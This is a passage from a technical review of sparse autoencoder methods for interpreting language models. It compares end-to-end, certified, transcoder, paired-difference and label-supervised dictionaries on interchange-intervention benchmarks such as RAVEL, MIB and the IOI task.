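The first term is the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The second is the usual sum of latent activations, weighted by φ. The language model stays fixed, and the loss no longer includes the squared error at the dictionary's own layer.

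This changes the gradient in the way the variance argument recommends. In the earlier example, the hidden vector had a component a of size 10 that didn't affect the answer and a component b of size 1 that determined it. Suppose a partly trained dictionary rebuilds a share r of the first and a share s of the second. The squared error is

100(1 − r)² + (1 − s)²

At r = s = 0, the reconstruction error has a slope of −200 in r and −2 in s, so its gradient is a hundred times larger for a, the component with no effect on the answer, than for b. The KL divergence has a slope of zero in r because rebuilding a leaves the answer unchanged, so only b contributes to its gradient.

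More generally, let δ be the reconstruction error, w the gradient of the log odds between two possible answers, and p the model's probability of one of them. For small errors, the KL divergence is about

½ · p(1 − p) · (w·δ)²

so it penalises only the part of the error that changes the answer.

Training on downstream effects also introduces a different bias, towards information that affects the model's output on the training text. A city's continent affects that output only if later text depends on it, and in most sentences about Paris it doesn't. Squared error penalises losing this information wherever it occurs, while the KL divergence penalises losing it only where the model uses it. A dictionary trained end to end on web text could therefore drop a variable that every RAVEL question tests.

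Braun and colleagues were more worried that the reconstruction might produce the right output by a different route through the later layers. They therefore trained another version with an added term,

(β/(L − l)) · Σ ||â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾||²

where l is the dictionary's layer, L is the number of layers, and the sum compares the hidden vectors at each later layer k with and without the reconstruction.

At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues compared three dictionaries that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts. The ordinary dictionary needed 69 active latents per token, the one trained only to preserve the model's output needed 28, and the one also trained to match later layers needed 37. These last two took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the ordinary one.

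The output-only dictionary did reach its output by a different route, with hidden vectors in later layers much further from the originals than with the ordinary dictionary. Its latents also differed a lot between random seeds, so many different sets of latents can produce nearly the same output. Training the dictionary to also match the original hidden vectors in later layers largely fixed both problems.

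### How these dictionaries score on swaps

Chaudhary and Geiger tested both versions on GPT-2 small, where they appear as the two Apollo dictionaries. The table gives disentangle scores for swapping a city's country and for swapping its continent. The Bloom dictionary is the closest comparison because it has the same basic architecture but was trained on squared error.

| Features swapped | Layer 1: country, continent | Layer 5: country, continent |
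|---|---|---|
| Masked neurons | 71, 72 | 73, 72 |
| Bloom dictionary | 43, 45 | 64, 62 |
| End-to-end, output only | 54, 52 | 44, 39 |
| End-to-end, output and later layers | 59, 57 | 44, 40 |

The end-to-end dictionaries beat Bloom's at layer 1, where Bloom's reconstructions destroyed about half of the model's answers, but lost by 20 to 23 points at layer 5. For country swaps at layer 5, Bloom's latents worked much better even though the end-to-end reconstructions preserved more of the model's answers. This result is more informative than the one for continent swaps, where Bloom's reconstructions also preserved more answers. Chaudhary and Geiger saw weak evidence that the end-to-end objective helps preserve what the model knows, but none that it helps separate one attribute from another.

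Some of the failure is damage to the model's answers. At layer 1, swapping the output-only dictionary's latents gave the right continent in only 24% of cases, both when the swap was supposed to change the continent and when it was supposed to leave it alone. Swapping neurons, which also barely separated the attributes, gave 46% and 48%. So on top of this poor separation, the dictionary's latents seem to have lost about half of the continent answers.

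This test provides limited evidence because it covers only 40 cities and one dictionary of each kind per layer, and these were early dictionaries with an L1 penalty. Their squared errors were also several times those of OpenAI's dictionary. Nothing in their training penalised these errors, so they aren't a fault in themselves. But a reconstruction far from any real hidden vector has only been trained to work for combinations of latents that occur in real text, so it may not work for the new combinations a swap creates.

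In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) removed most of these confounds. The dictionaries were top-k autoencoders with about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B, and the end-to-end loss kept the squared error at the dictionary's own layer alongside the KL divergence. The comparison dictionaries were trained on the same text in the same order. The end-to-end dictionaries preserved the model's predictions about equally well, but they scored notably lower on RAVEL and did worse on absorption. This is the best evidence that poor reconstruction doesn't fully explain the GPT-2 result.

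Karvonen suggests that end-to-end dictionaries might be more faithful to the model's computations and still score lower, because the benchmarks reward concepts that people find easy to separate. That is possible, but Braun and colleagues found differences between seeds that are evidence against it for the output-only version. If retraining produces different latents, they can't all be the model's own variables.

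### A short finetune

Karvonen also tried adding the KL divergence only at the end of training. The loss was

½(||x − x̂||² + α · KL)

with α reset on every batch so that the two terms were equally large. Using this loss for just the last 25 million tokens reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 20 to 50%, and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training.

The finetune raised RAVEL scores substantially for dictionaries with an L1 penalty but lowered them for top-k dictionaries. Karvonen's explanation is that the L1 penalty makes activations too small, which leaves more for the finetune to correct. Swapping a latent whose activations are too small moves the hidden vector too little, so correcting their size would strengthen swaps without separating any concepts. If the finetune had produced better-separated latents, the top-k dictionaries should have improved too.

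Another of Karvonen's experiments supports this reading. Restricting the finetune to a very small, rank-2 change in the dictionary's weights still gave more than half of the improvement in the model's predictions. So a dictionary can preserve the model's output much better without reorganising its latents.

Dictionaries trained on squared error still perform best. In October 2026, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reported RAVEL scores of 0.73 to 0.745 for several Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with 400 to 800 active latents. The supervised skyline in *SAEBench* is 0.87.

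### Why preserving outputs doesn't guarantee good swaps

Write dᵢ for the decoder direction of latent i and fᵢ for its activation. A dictionary preserves the output if, for every ordinary hidden vector h,

model(c + Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ) = model(h)

where the sum runs over all the latents and c is the decoder's offset. For a swap to succeed, some group G of latents must satisfy

model(h + Σ (fᵢ(s) − fᵢ(h))dᵢ) = the expected answer

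for every pair of base and source vectors h and s, with the sum running only over G. The first condition doesn't restrict how the latents divide up the total, but the second depends on exactly that.

Suppose a model has to choose between "is", "are", "was" and "were". Its hidden vector has one coordinate for number (+1 for singular, −1 for plural) and one for tense (+1 for present, −1 for past), so "was" is (1, −1) and "are" is (−1, 1). The later layers use each coordinate's sign to choose the verb. Copying the number coordinate from an "are" sentence into a "was" sentence should produce "were", at (−1, −1).

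A dictionary could have one latent for each verb, pointing at that verb's vector. Exactly one latent would then be active at a time, and the reconstruction would be perfect.

| Latents swapped | Vector after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, −1) | was |
| "was" | (0, 0) | undecided |
| "are" | (0, 0) | undecided |
| "is" or "were" | (1, −1) | was |
| "was" and "are" | (−1, 1) | are |

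Swapping any one latent or any combination of them fails, because the "is" and "were" latents are inactive on both inputs. A dictionary with separate latents for singular, plural, present and past succeeds, because swapping the singular and plural latents gives (−1, −1).

Both dictionaries have zero squared error, zero KL divergence and no error in any later layer. Only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them and, as with absorption, it is lower for the wrong one.

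Training could also move gradually from the good dictionary to the bad one. Rotating the good dictionary's four latents together by 45 degrees produces the bad one. Reconstruction stays perfect at every angle in between, so an end-to-end loss provides no gradient against the rotation. Meanwhile, the sum of activations falls steadily from 2 to about 1.41. Swapping the two latents that began on the number axis works for every pair of verbs up to 22.5 degrees, then starts to fail.

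Muratore and Mathis's method also takes its training targets from the unmodified model, but it applies them to swapped vectors instead of reconstructions, and it performed on par with DAS. So it seems to matter whether training includes swaps, not just whether it uses the model's output.

### Certifying a reconstruction

Researchers can now put a guarantee on how well a dictionary preserves a model's predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens*, prove an upper limit on a language model's average prediction loss, calculated through the dictionary. With unlimited test data, the limit is the sum of three terms:

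- the loss when the reconstruction replaces the hidden vector, using only latents that were active in a separate calibration sample
- the average absolute change in loss that the reconstruction causes
- the share of test inputs that need a latent missing from the calibration sample, multiplied by the largest possible difference in loss

When data is limited, the certificate includes a margin for sampling error. It counts as informative if its limit is below the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, 16.97 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. The model's own loss was 5.29 bits.

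| Layer of Llama-3-8B | Loss with reconstruction | Average change in loss | Limit with unlimited data | Same top token as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 26.29 | 1% |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 19.32 | 15% |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 17.05 | 18% |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 12.52 | 36% |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 7.17 | 67% |

No amount of data can certify the dictionaries tested at layers 4 to 16, partly because the limit counts the damage twice, in both the loss with the reconstruction and the average change. But the last column shows that the reconstructions were also very poor. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the problem to larger errors in the early and middle layers, which later layers amplified. They kept only the 64 largest activations for every dictionary, regardless of the rule used in training, which may have made some look worse. The choice of layer mattered much less in GPT-2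 small.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a dictionary is useful for swaps. The layer 20 dictionary passes even though its reconstruction changes the model's top prediction almost two thirds of the time. More importantly, the two verb dictionaries would get the same certificate if the calibration sample included all four verbs. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say their certificate concerns only predictions, not the causal meaning of individual latents.

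A failed certificate is more informative, at least for tests like RAVEL in *SAEBench* that discard the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction alone ruins most predictions, swaps within it are unlikely to work. MIB adds the error back, so a dictionary that fails the certificate could still score reasonably well there.

### Other ways to use downstream effects

Several other designs use information about later computation but no labels for a causal variable. The evidence for them comes mostly from steering, probing and interpretability scores, so their effect on interchange accuracy is still unknown.

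**Gradient-weighted selection.** Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, keep the squared error but change which latents a top-k autoencoder activates. If z is a latent's activation before selection and g is the slope of the model's prediction loss along its decoder direction, they rank latents by

z(1 + β|g|)

with β = 100,000. In the example with a and b, the latent for a has an activation of 10 and a slope of zero, so it scores 10. The latent for b has an activation of 1 and outranks it if its slope exceeds 0.00009. In the trained dictionary, average slopes were between 0.00002 and 0.00003, so a component this small would need three or four times the usual influence to be chosen first.

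Adding one of the resulting directions to GPT-2 small raised the probability of its associated tokens over five times as much as adding one from an ordinary top-k dictionary, and raised the probability of other tokens less. Most of the gain came from having fewer latents with no effect. That should help a mask find usable latents, but the method still scores each latent by its influence, whether or not it changes only one variable. In the verb example, all four of the bad dictionary's latents strongly affect the output.

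Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, filter the hidden vectors before training the dictionary. They use 1,000 prompts to estimate the average Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes at one layer affect the final hidden vectors. They then keep only the 1,536 directions that it amplifies most, out of 2,304 in Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers limited to a few features did better on the filtered vectors than on the originals. Filtering helped only slightly once the vectors went through the paper's new type of autoencoder, and only when the classifier could use very few latents. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues say they aren't trying to close the gap with supervised methods.

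Averaging could also discard the variables that interchange tests need. If a direction raises an answer's score in half of contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, its average effect is zero. The position of a multiple-choice answer may behave like this, since "second option" favours B in one question and R in another. Hoang and colleagues found a similar pattern in latents involved in copying from the prompt or following its rules. Removing one of these usually had scattered effects on the output, more so than removing a country latent, because the right output depended on the prompt's contents.

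**Jacobian sparse autoencoders.** Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to constraining latents separately. They train one dictionary on the input to an MLP and another on its output, with the loss

||x − x̂||² + ||y − ŷ||² + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

Here x and y are the MLP's input and output, k is the number of active latents in each dictionary, and Jᵢⱼ is the effect of a small change in input latent j on output latent i. The last term favours latents that each affect only a few others. It made the connections much sparser in Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, with only a slight loss in reconstruction quality.

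This could help with swaps, because a latent with few connections has fewer ways to cause side effects. But the penalty covers only one MLP, and a swapped hidden vector passes through many more layers. The few connections that remain might also be the wrong ones. For example, a latent for "Paris" could affect a single output latent that carries both the country and the continent.

Dhor and Chen propose penalising a dictionary when its features at one layer don't predict their own values at the next. At the same sparsity, the penalty reduced the distance between estimates from two halves of the data by 41%. This is evidence that the dictionary is more reproducible, but it doesn't show that swaps work better. Dhor and Chen expected features that are consistent across layers to have an advantage, but the advantage reversed when they selected features by variance, so the benefit depends on the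 selection method.

A transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output through a layer of sparse latents (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026). A cross-layer transcoder also predicts contributions to the outputs of later MLPs. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a direct linear path from input to output, leaving the latents to capture what a linear map can't predict. In models of up to 2 billion parameters, these *skip transcoders* damaged predictions less than sparse autoencoders did, and their latents were easier to describe.

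Transcoders are usually still trained on squared error, measured at a later point in the model, so they can miss an output component that is small but influential. Karvonen notes that when cross-layer transcoders replace a model's MLPs, the resulting model matches the original's output only about half the time.

MIB's swaps don't transfer directly to transcoders, because a transcoder's latents describe only what an MLP adds to the residual stream. If earlier layers have already written "France" to the stream, swapping the latents of one later MLP leaves that information in place. A fair comparison would therefore have to apply DAS to the same MLP outputs, at a layer where swapping the whole output changes the answer. In Makelov and colleagues' GPT-2 test, swapping the whole MLP output didn't change the answer.

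## Whether adding labels or paired examples to dictionary training narrows the gap

Labels and paired examples can help a dictionary separate concepts it would otherwise mix, but the evidence comes from small, controlled tests, and none of the main studies used RAVEL or MIB. The best result on a causal test came from dictionaries trained without labels. On the sentences about Mary and John, ordinary top-k autoencoders edited GPT-2 small's answers almost as well as features computed from labels. But that test was much easier for dictionaries than an interchange intervention with a learned mask, so the result doesn't show that the gap with DAS has closed.

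### Training on differences between inputs

The weakest form of supervision is a pair of inputs that differ in some concepts and share others. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) trains a dictionary on the difference between the two inputs' hidden vectors. One text might describe a frame as pretty, pink, round and matte, and the other as ugly, grey, round and metallic. The shape cancels out, so the difference contains only the three concepts that changed, which nobody has to name.

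The encoder and decoder are linear apart from an offset, so activations can be negative. The training objective is to minimise the squared error of the reconstructed difference while limiting the average number of active latents. In practice, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute activations instead.

Training on differences can reverse the sparsity penalty's effect in the earlier verb example, where it favoured one latent per verb over separate latents for number and tense. Suppose a dictionary has two latents. They could be number and tense, or the same two directions rotated by 45 degrees, so that one runs from "was" to "are" and the other from "were" to "is". Both versions rebuild every difference exactly.

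| Change | Number and tense latents: active, sum | Rotated latents: active, sum |
|---|---|---|
| Number only ("was" to "were") | 1, 2 | 2, 2.83 |
| Tense only ("was" to "is") | 1, 2 | 2, 2.83 |
| Both ("was" to "are") | 2, 4 | 1, 2.83 |
| Average over all pairs of verbs | 1.33, 2.67 | 1.67, 2.83 |

The number and tense latents now have the lower penalty by both measures. In the general proof, perfect reconstruction determines the latents up to an invertible linear mixture of the true concepts. Any mixing beyond reordering and rescaling makes the activations less sparse on average, so the sparsity limit rules it out.

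The proof needs four assumptions:

- The hidden vector is a linear function of the concepts.
- The concepts that change in at least one pair have linearly independent directions, so there can't be more of them than the vector has dimensions.
- Together, the observed changes span the whole space of these concepts.
- For any two of these concepts, some pairs change the first but not the second. The sizes of the changes also vary continuously.

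(The verbs break the continuity condition, since each change has a fixed size, but the right latents still win.)

The fourth assumption is a problem for RAVEL. Separating country from continent requires pairs of cities that share a country but differ in continent, and these exist only in a few countries, such as Turkey. Country and language are easier to separate, because Zurich and Geneva share a country but not a main language. Answer position and answer letter are easier still, because a researcher can write questions with any option letters.

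The proof also assumes that the dictionary has exactly as many latents as changing concepts. With four latents, the verb dictionary could include both the original and the rotated directions, which would lower the average sum to 2.28. Changing "was" to "are" would then activate a combined latent and leave the number latent inactive, much as in absorption. Joshi and colleagues found that extra latents made the match with the true concepts much worse, although steering improved.

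### Results with correlated concepts

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, with as many latents as the hidden vector has dimensions. The scores are average correlations between each concept and its best-matching latent, the measure used earlier for the generated sentences.

| Data | Paired differences | Best ordinary dictionary | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
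| Language of single words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two concepts that can change together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Occupational biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The advantage is largest for correlated concepts, where the ordinary dictionaries scored 0.50 to 0.58. Each pair in that data set changed at most one of the two concepts, so the pairs separated concepts that were mixed together in the individual texts. On the four realistic data sets, the probes did best. The method's lead over ordinary dictionaries was small on refusal and unreliable on the biographies, where its score had a standard deviation of 0.21. In the tests with generated sentences described earlier, Mueller and colleagues also found that paired differences still worked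 when the concepts were completely correlated.

Most of the steering evidence is geometric, because Joshi and colleagues mainly compared each steering direction with the difference between two held-out hidden vectors. A direction for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, transferred well to words for household objects. In generated text, their gender direction produced female pronouns at a lower steering strength than a direction from Gemma Scope did.

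An interchange intervention would be a natural next test. Like DAS, a paired-difference dictionary could start from the difference s − h between the source and base vectors, keep the latents chosen by a mask, and add their decoded sum to h. Success would be informative only at a middle layer, because copying the whole source vector is often enough near the output.

These dictionaries may also need more supervision than the lack of labels suggests. Joshi and colleagues say that pairs can come from uniformly sampling any two prompts in a data set, but their experiments used existing benchmarks with contrasting pairs. Two random web pages differ in many ways, and over a large sample the number of changing concepts would probably exceed the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's hidden vector, which would break the second assumption. Choosing pairs that differ in only a few respects avoids this, but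 that choice also determines which concepts the dictionary can find.

### Reserving latents for named concepts

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserved some latents for concepts on a fixed list and left the rest free. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. The dictionary for each layer had 10,000 free latents and six reserved ones, one per attribute.

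The first stage of training uses no labels. The second minimises

reconstruction + 0.001 · sparsity + binding + 0.01 · decorrelation + 0.5 · value

The first two terms are the usual ones. The other three do the following:

- **Binding** is a cross-entropy loss that makes the reserved latent for the attribute in the question more active than the other five.
- **Decorrelation** penalises covariance between reserved and free latents, which discourages the free latents from carrying the same information.
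- **Value** requires a small extra network to predict the first token of the answer from the activation of the right reserved latent.

To test control, Yang and colleagues asked the model for a fact such as someone's birth date and added the decoder direction of the university latent to the hidden vector. The swap succeeded if the model named that person's university instead. At layer 6, the success rate was 54% at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10. The abstract gives 94.8%, and the detailed results don't explain the difference. In three quarters of the failed swaps at strength 2, the model still gave the right type of answer, such as the wrong university.

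Removing the new losses one at a time shows what each contributes. The second column of the table gives the percentage of questions for which the correct reserved latent was the most active, using wordings not seen in training (chance is 17%).

| Losses used | Right latent most active | Successful swaps | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91% | 85% | 2 |
| Without binding | 17% | 5% | 0.1 |
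| Without decorrelation | 69% | 5% | 10 |
| Without value | 17% | 72% | 100 |

This is another case where detecting an attribute and controlling the answer don't always go together. Without decorrelation, the reserved latents usually detected the attribute but hardly ever controlled the answer. When the value loss was removed instead, they detected nothing, yet swaps often worked at very high strength. So labelling a latent isn't enough to make it useful for interventions, and the other losses matter a lot.

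A reserved latent represents *which attribute* the question is about, whereas a RAVEL feature must represent the attribute's value, such as France or Japan. The intervention is also closer to steering than to an interchange.

Results were much worse on two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The questions covered 20 relations and 60 people. The reserved latents identified the relation at each step perfectly, but at most 7.9% of swaps succeeded. With an ordinary dictionary, 1.5 to 2.7% succeeded, about the same as guessing among 60 people. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the final answer from many token positions, so editing one position can't redirect it.

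These comparisons also favor the labelled dictionary, because each swap adds the direction of a single latent, and an ordinary dictionary may spread the concept over many. A learned mask could combine those latents, but Yang and colleagues tested neither a learned mask nor DAS. Their only supervised baseline in the two-step test, a linear probe, did worse than the labelled dictionary. In a larger test with 91 relations from a knowledge base, the reserved latents usually still detected the right relation, but that test included no swaps.

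Two studies apply similar ideas to image models. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) found that a dictionary of 65,536 latents for an image encoder missed 27 to 45% of the concepts on two lists based on its training images. Deleting weak latents and adding labelled ones for a chosen list improved steering scores by 14.5% on average. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) gave each concept a fixed block of latents in an image generator's prompt representation. Swapping blocks changed a character's hair colour in all of the 50 or so images the team inspected, but sometimes altered other parts of the picture. Neither result is much evidence about interchange accuracy in language models, though the missing concepts show that a large dictionary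 can still have gaps.

### Features computed directly from labels

A fully supervised dictionary needs no training if one can average over labelled examples. Makelov and colleagues built one for GPT-2 small's sentences about Mary and John, using the three attributes mentioned earlier: the repeated name, the other name and their order. The direction for "the other name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average m over all sentences. An activation is then approximately

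m + u(other name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

and changing Mary to Mike means subtracting the direction for Mary and adding the one for Mike.

They applied this to the attention heads that earlier research had identified as doing the task. Replacing the heads' activations with these three-part reconstructions largely preserved the model's preference for the right name. Removing the reconstructions and keeping only the average and the leftover error largely destroyed it. To test control, they compared each edit with a direct replacement, taking the activations from the same sentence with Mike in Mary's place. Makelov and colleagues found that the two gave the same next token over 80% of the time. (Edits of the repeated name were uninformative, because doing nothing gave nearly the same agreement.)

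This is good evidence that labels can produce useful directions without any training on the model's output. But Makelov and colleagues still used knowledge of the model's computation to choose the attributes and heads. When they instead described each sentence by its first, second and third names, the approximation was poor.

The method also depends on the attributes varying independently. For cities, the average for France would include the direction for Europe. Makelov and colleagues recommend least-squares regression when attributes are correlated, but that wouldn't separate country from continent, because every French city is also European. One could subtract any vector from the Europe direction and add it to the direction of every European country without changing the fit. So even complete labels don't determine how to divide the two if the only goal is reconstruction. DAS is also trained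 on whether a swap produces the right answer to each question, which is information the labels don't provide.

### When ordinary dictionaries nearly matched the labelled one

In the first version of this work, ordinary dictionaries with an L1 penalty performed much worse than the supervised features. Dictionaries trained on the task's own sentences could be used to edit the order of the names, but had little success with the names themselves. With dictionaries trained on web text, edits often had to change 32 or more latents to have a clear effect, and sometimes replaced almost the whole reconstruction. The web-text dictionaries did about as well as dictionaries trained on the task with their decoder directions frozen at random values.

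In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) then improved the training and searched more carefully for good dictionaries. For each part of the model, they compared 14 checkpoints at each of four sparsity penalties and chose the checkpoint whose edits came closest to the target activations. They also tried gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Edits that exchanged only two latents now came close to the supervised edits. Top-k autoencoders with three active latents did even better in most cases.

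*Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024) describes the dictionaries as "on par" with supervised features, but also says that top-k autoencoders "almost match" them. "Almost match" fits the results better. Still, the improvement is large, and it shows that training for reconstruction and sparsity can produce features that control a model well.

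Several differences explain why the same success hasn't appeared in MIB or RAVEL. The most important is that the successful edit's target comes from the same sentence with one attribute changed, so everything that differs between the two activations is relevant. In RAVEL, the source city usually differs from the base in several attributes, so the edit has to separate the one being changed from the rest. Often no real city differs from the base in only that attribute and could serve as a target.

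If a dictionary had a separate latent for every combination of the two names and their order, exchanging the latent for "Mary first, John repeated" for the one for "Mike first, John repeated" would pass the edit test perfectly, even though neither latent isolates a name or the order. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. Edits with the gated dictionaries removed more of it than edits with the supervised ones, but not all of it.

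The test also chooses latents separately for each edit, by searching for the exchange that comes closest to the target activation, whereas a learned mask must use the same latents for every pair of inputs. Searching for each edit helps a lot when a concept is split across latents. Makelov and colleagues found that ordinary dictionaries spread the order of the names, which has only two values, over ten or more latents with no clear meaning. Choosing latents by how well they matched the attribute's value, instead of by search, gave noticeably worse results.

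Training data probably matters too. The successful dictionaries were trained for 2,000 passes over 20,000 sentences built from a few templates, in which little besides the three attributes varied. The top-k autoencoders had three active latents because the researchers knew there were three attributes. The public dictionaries in MIB had to represent all kinds of ordinary text.

A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Makelov and colleagues gave a model trained on children's stories prompts saying that a child loves an animal and a sport and "really loved both". When they edited the animal with supervised features, the model ranked the right animal first among six in 73% of cases, close to the 77% from copying the vector from another prompt. Top-k autoencoders trained on the stories did worse, even when the edit changed eight latents. So a better dictionary design wasn't enough without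 data from the task, at least for this small model.

The supervised features in these tests were also simple averages, which DAS could improve on, so matching them doesn't imply matching DAS.

### Concepts that nobody labelled

Dictionaries are meant to find variables nobody thought of beforehand, and adding labels partly defeats that purpose. Makelov and colleagues note that finding the right attributes can take substantial work for each task, and more as the number of attributes grows. For new tasks, they suggest studying only a few key attributes at one location.

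A partly labelled dictionary could in principle support interventions on both listed and unlisted concepts. AlignSAE keeps thousands of free latents for unlisted concepts, and its first training stage, which uses no labels, helps keep them distinct. Without that stage, a measure of redundancy among the free latents was 33 times as high. But Yang and colleagues don't test whether the free latents are useful for interventions on unlisted concepts. They also don't isolate the labels' effect on reconstruction error. Their dictionary's error was about 1,100 times as large at layer 6 as at layer 0, but the two layers contain very different vectors. Isolating the labels' effect would require a comparison with an unlabelled dictionary at the same layer.

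Labelling can also make unlisted concepts harder to find. Kulkarni and colleagues choose which latents to delete based partly on how well each latent matches an existing list of visual concepts. A latent for a real concept missing from that list could score low and be deleted.

For the listed concepts, a labelled latent is much more like a DAS direction than like an ordinary latent. Passing an interchange test shows that a suitable direction exists, which DAS could have shown without a dictionary, but not that unsupervised training would find it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their one-to-one match between concepts and latents comes from the supervised training and needn't reflect how the model organises those concepts.

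A better test would label only some of the attributes. One could reserve latents for a city's country, train the rest of the dictionary without labels, and then change the city's language using a mask over the free latents. The baseline would be an ordinary dictionary of the same size, trained on the same text. If language swaps improved, the labels would have helped the dictionary separate concepts more generally. If only country swaps improved, the labels would have done little more than add a few supervised directions.
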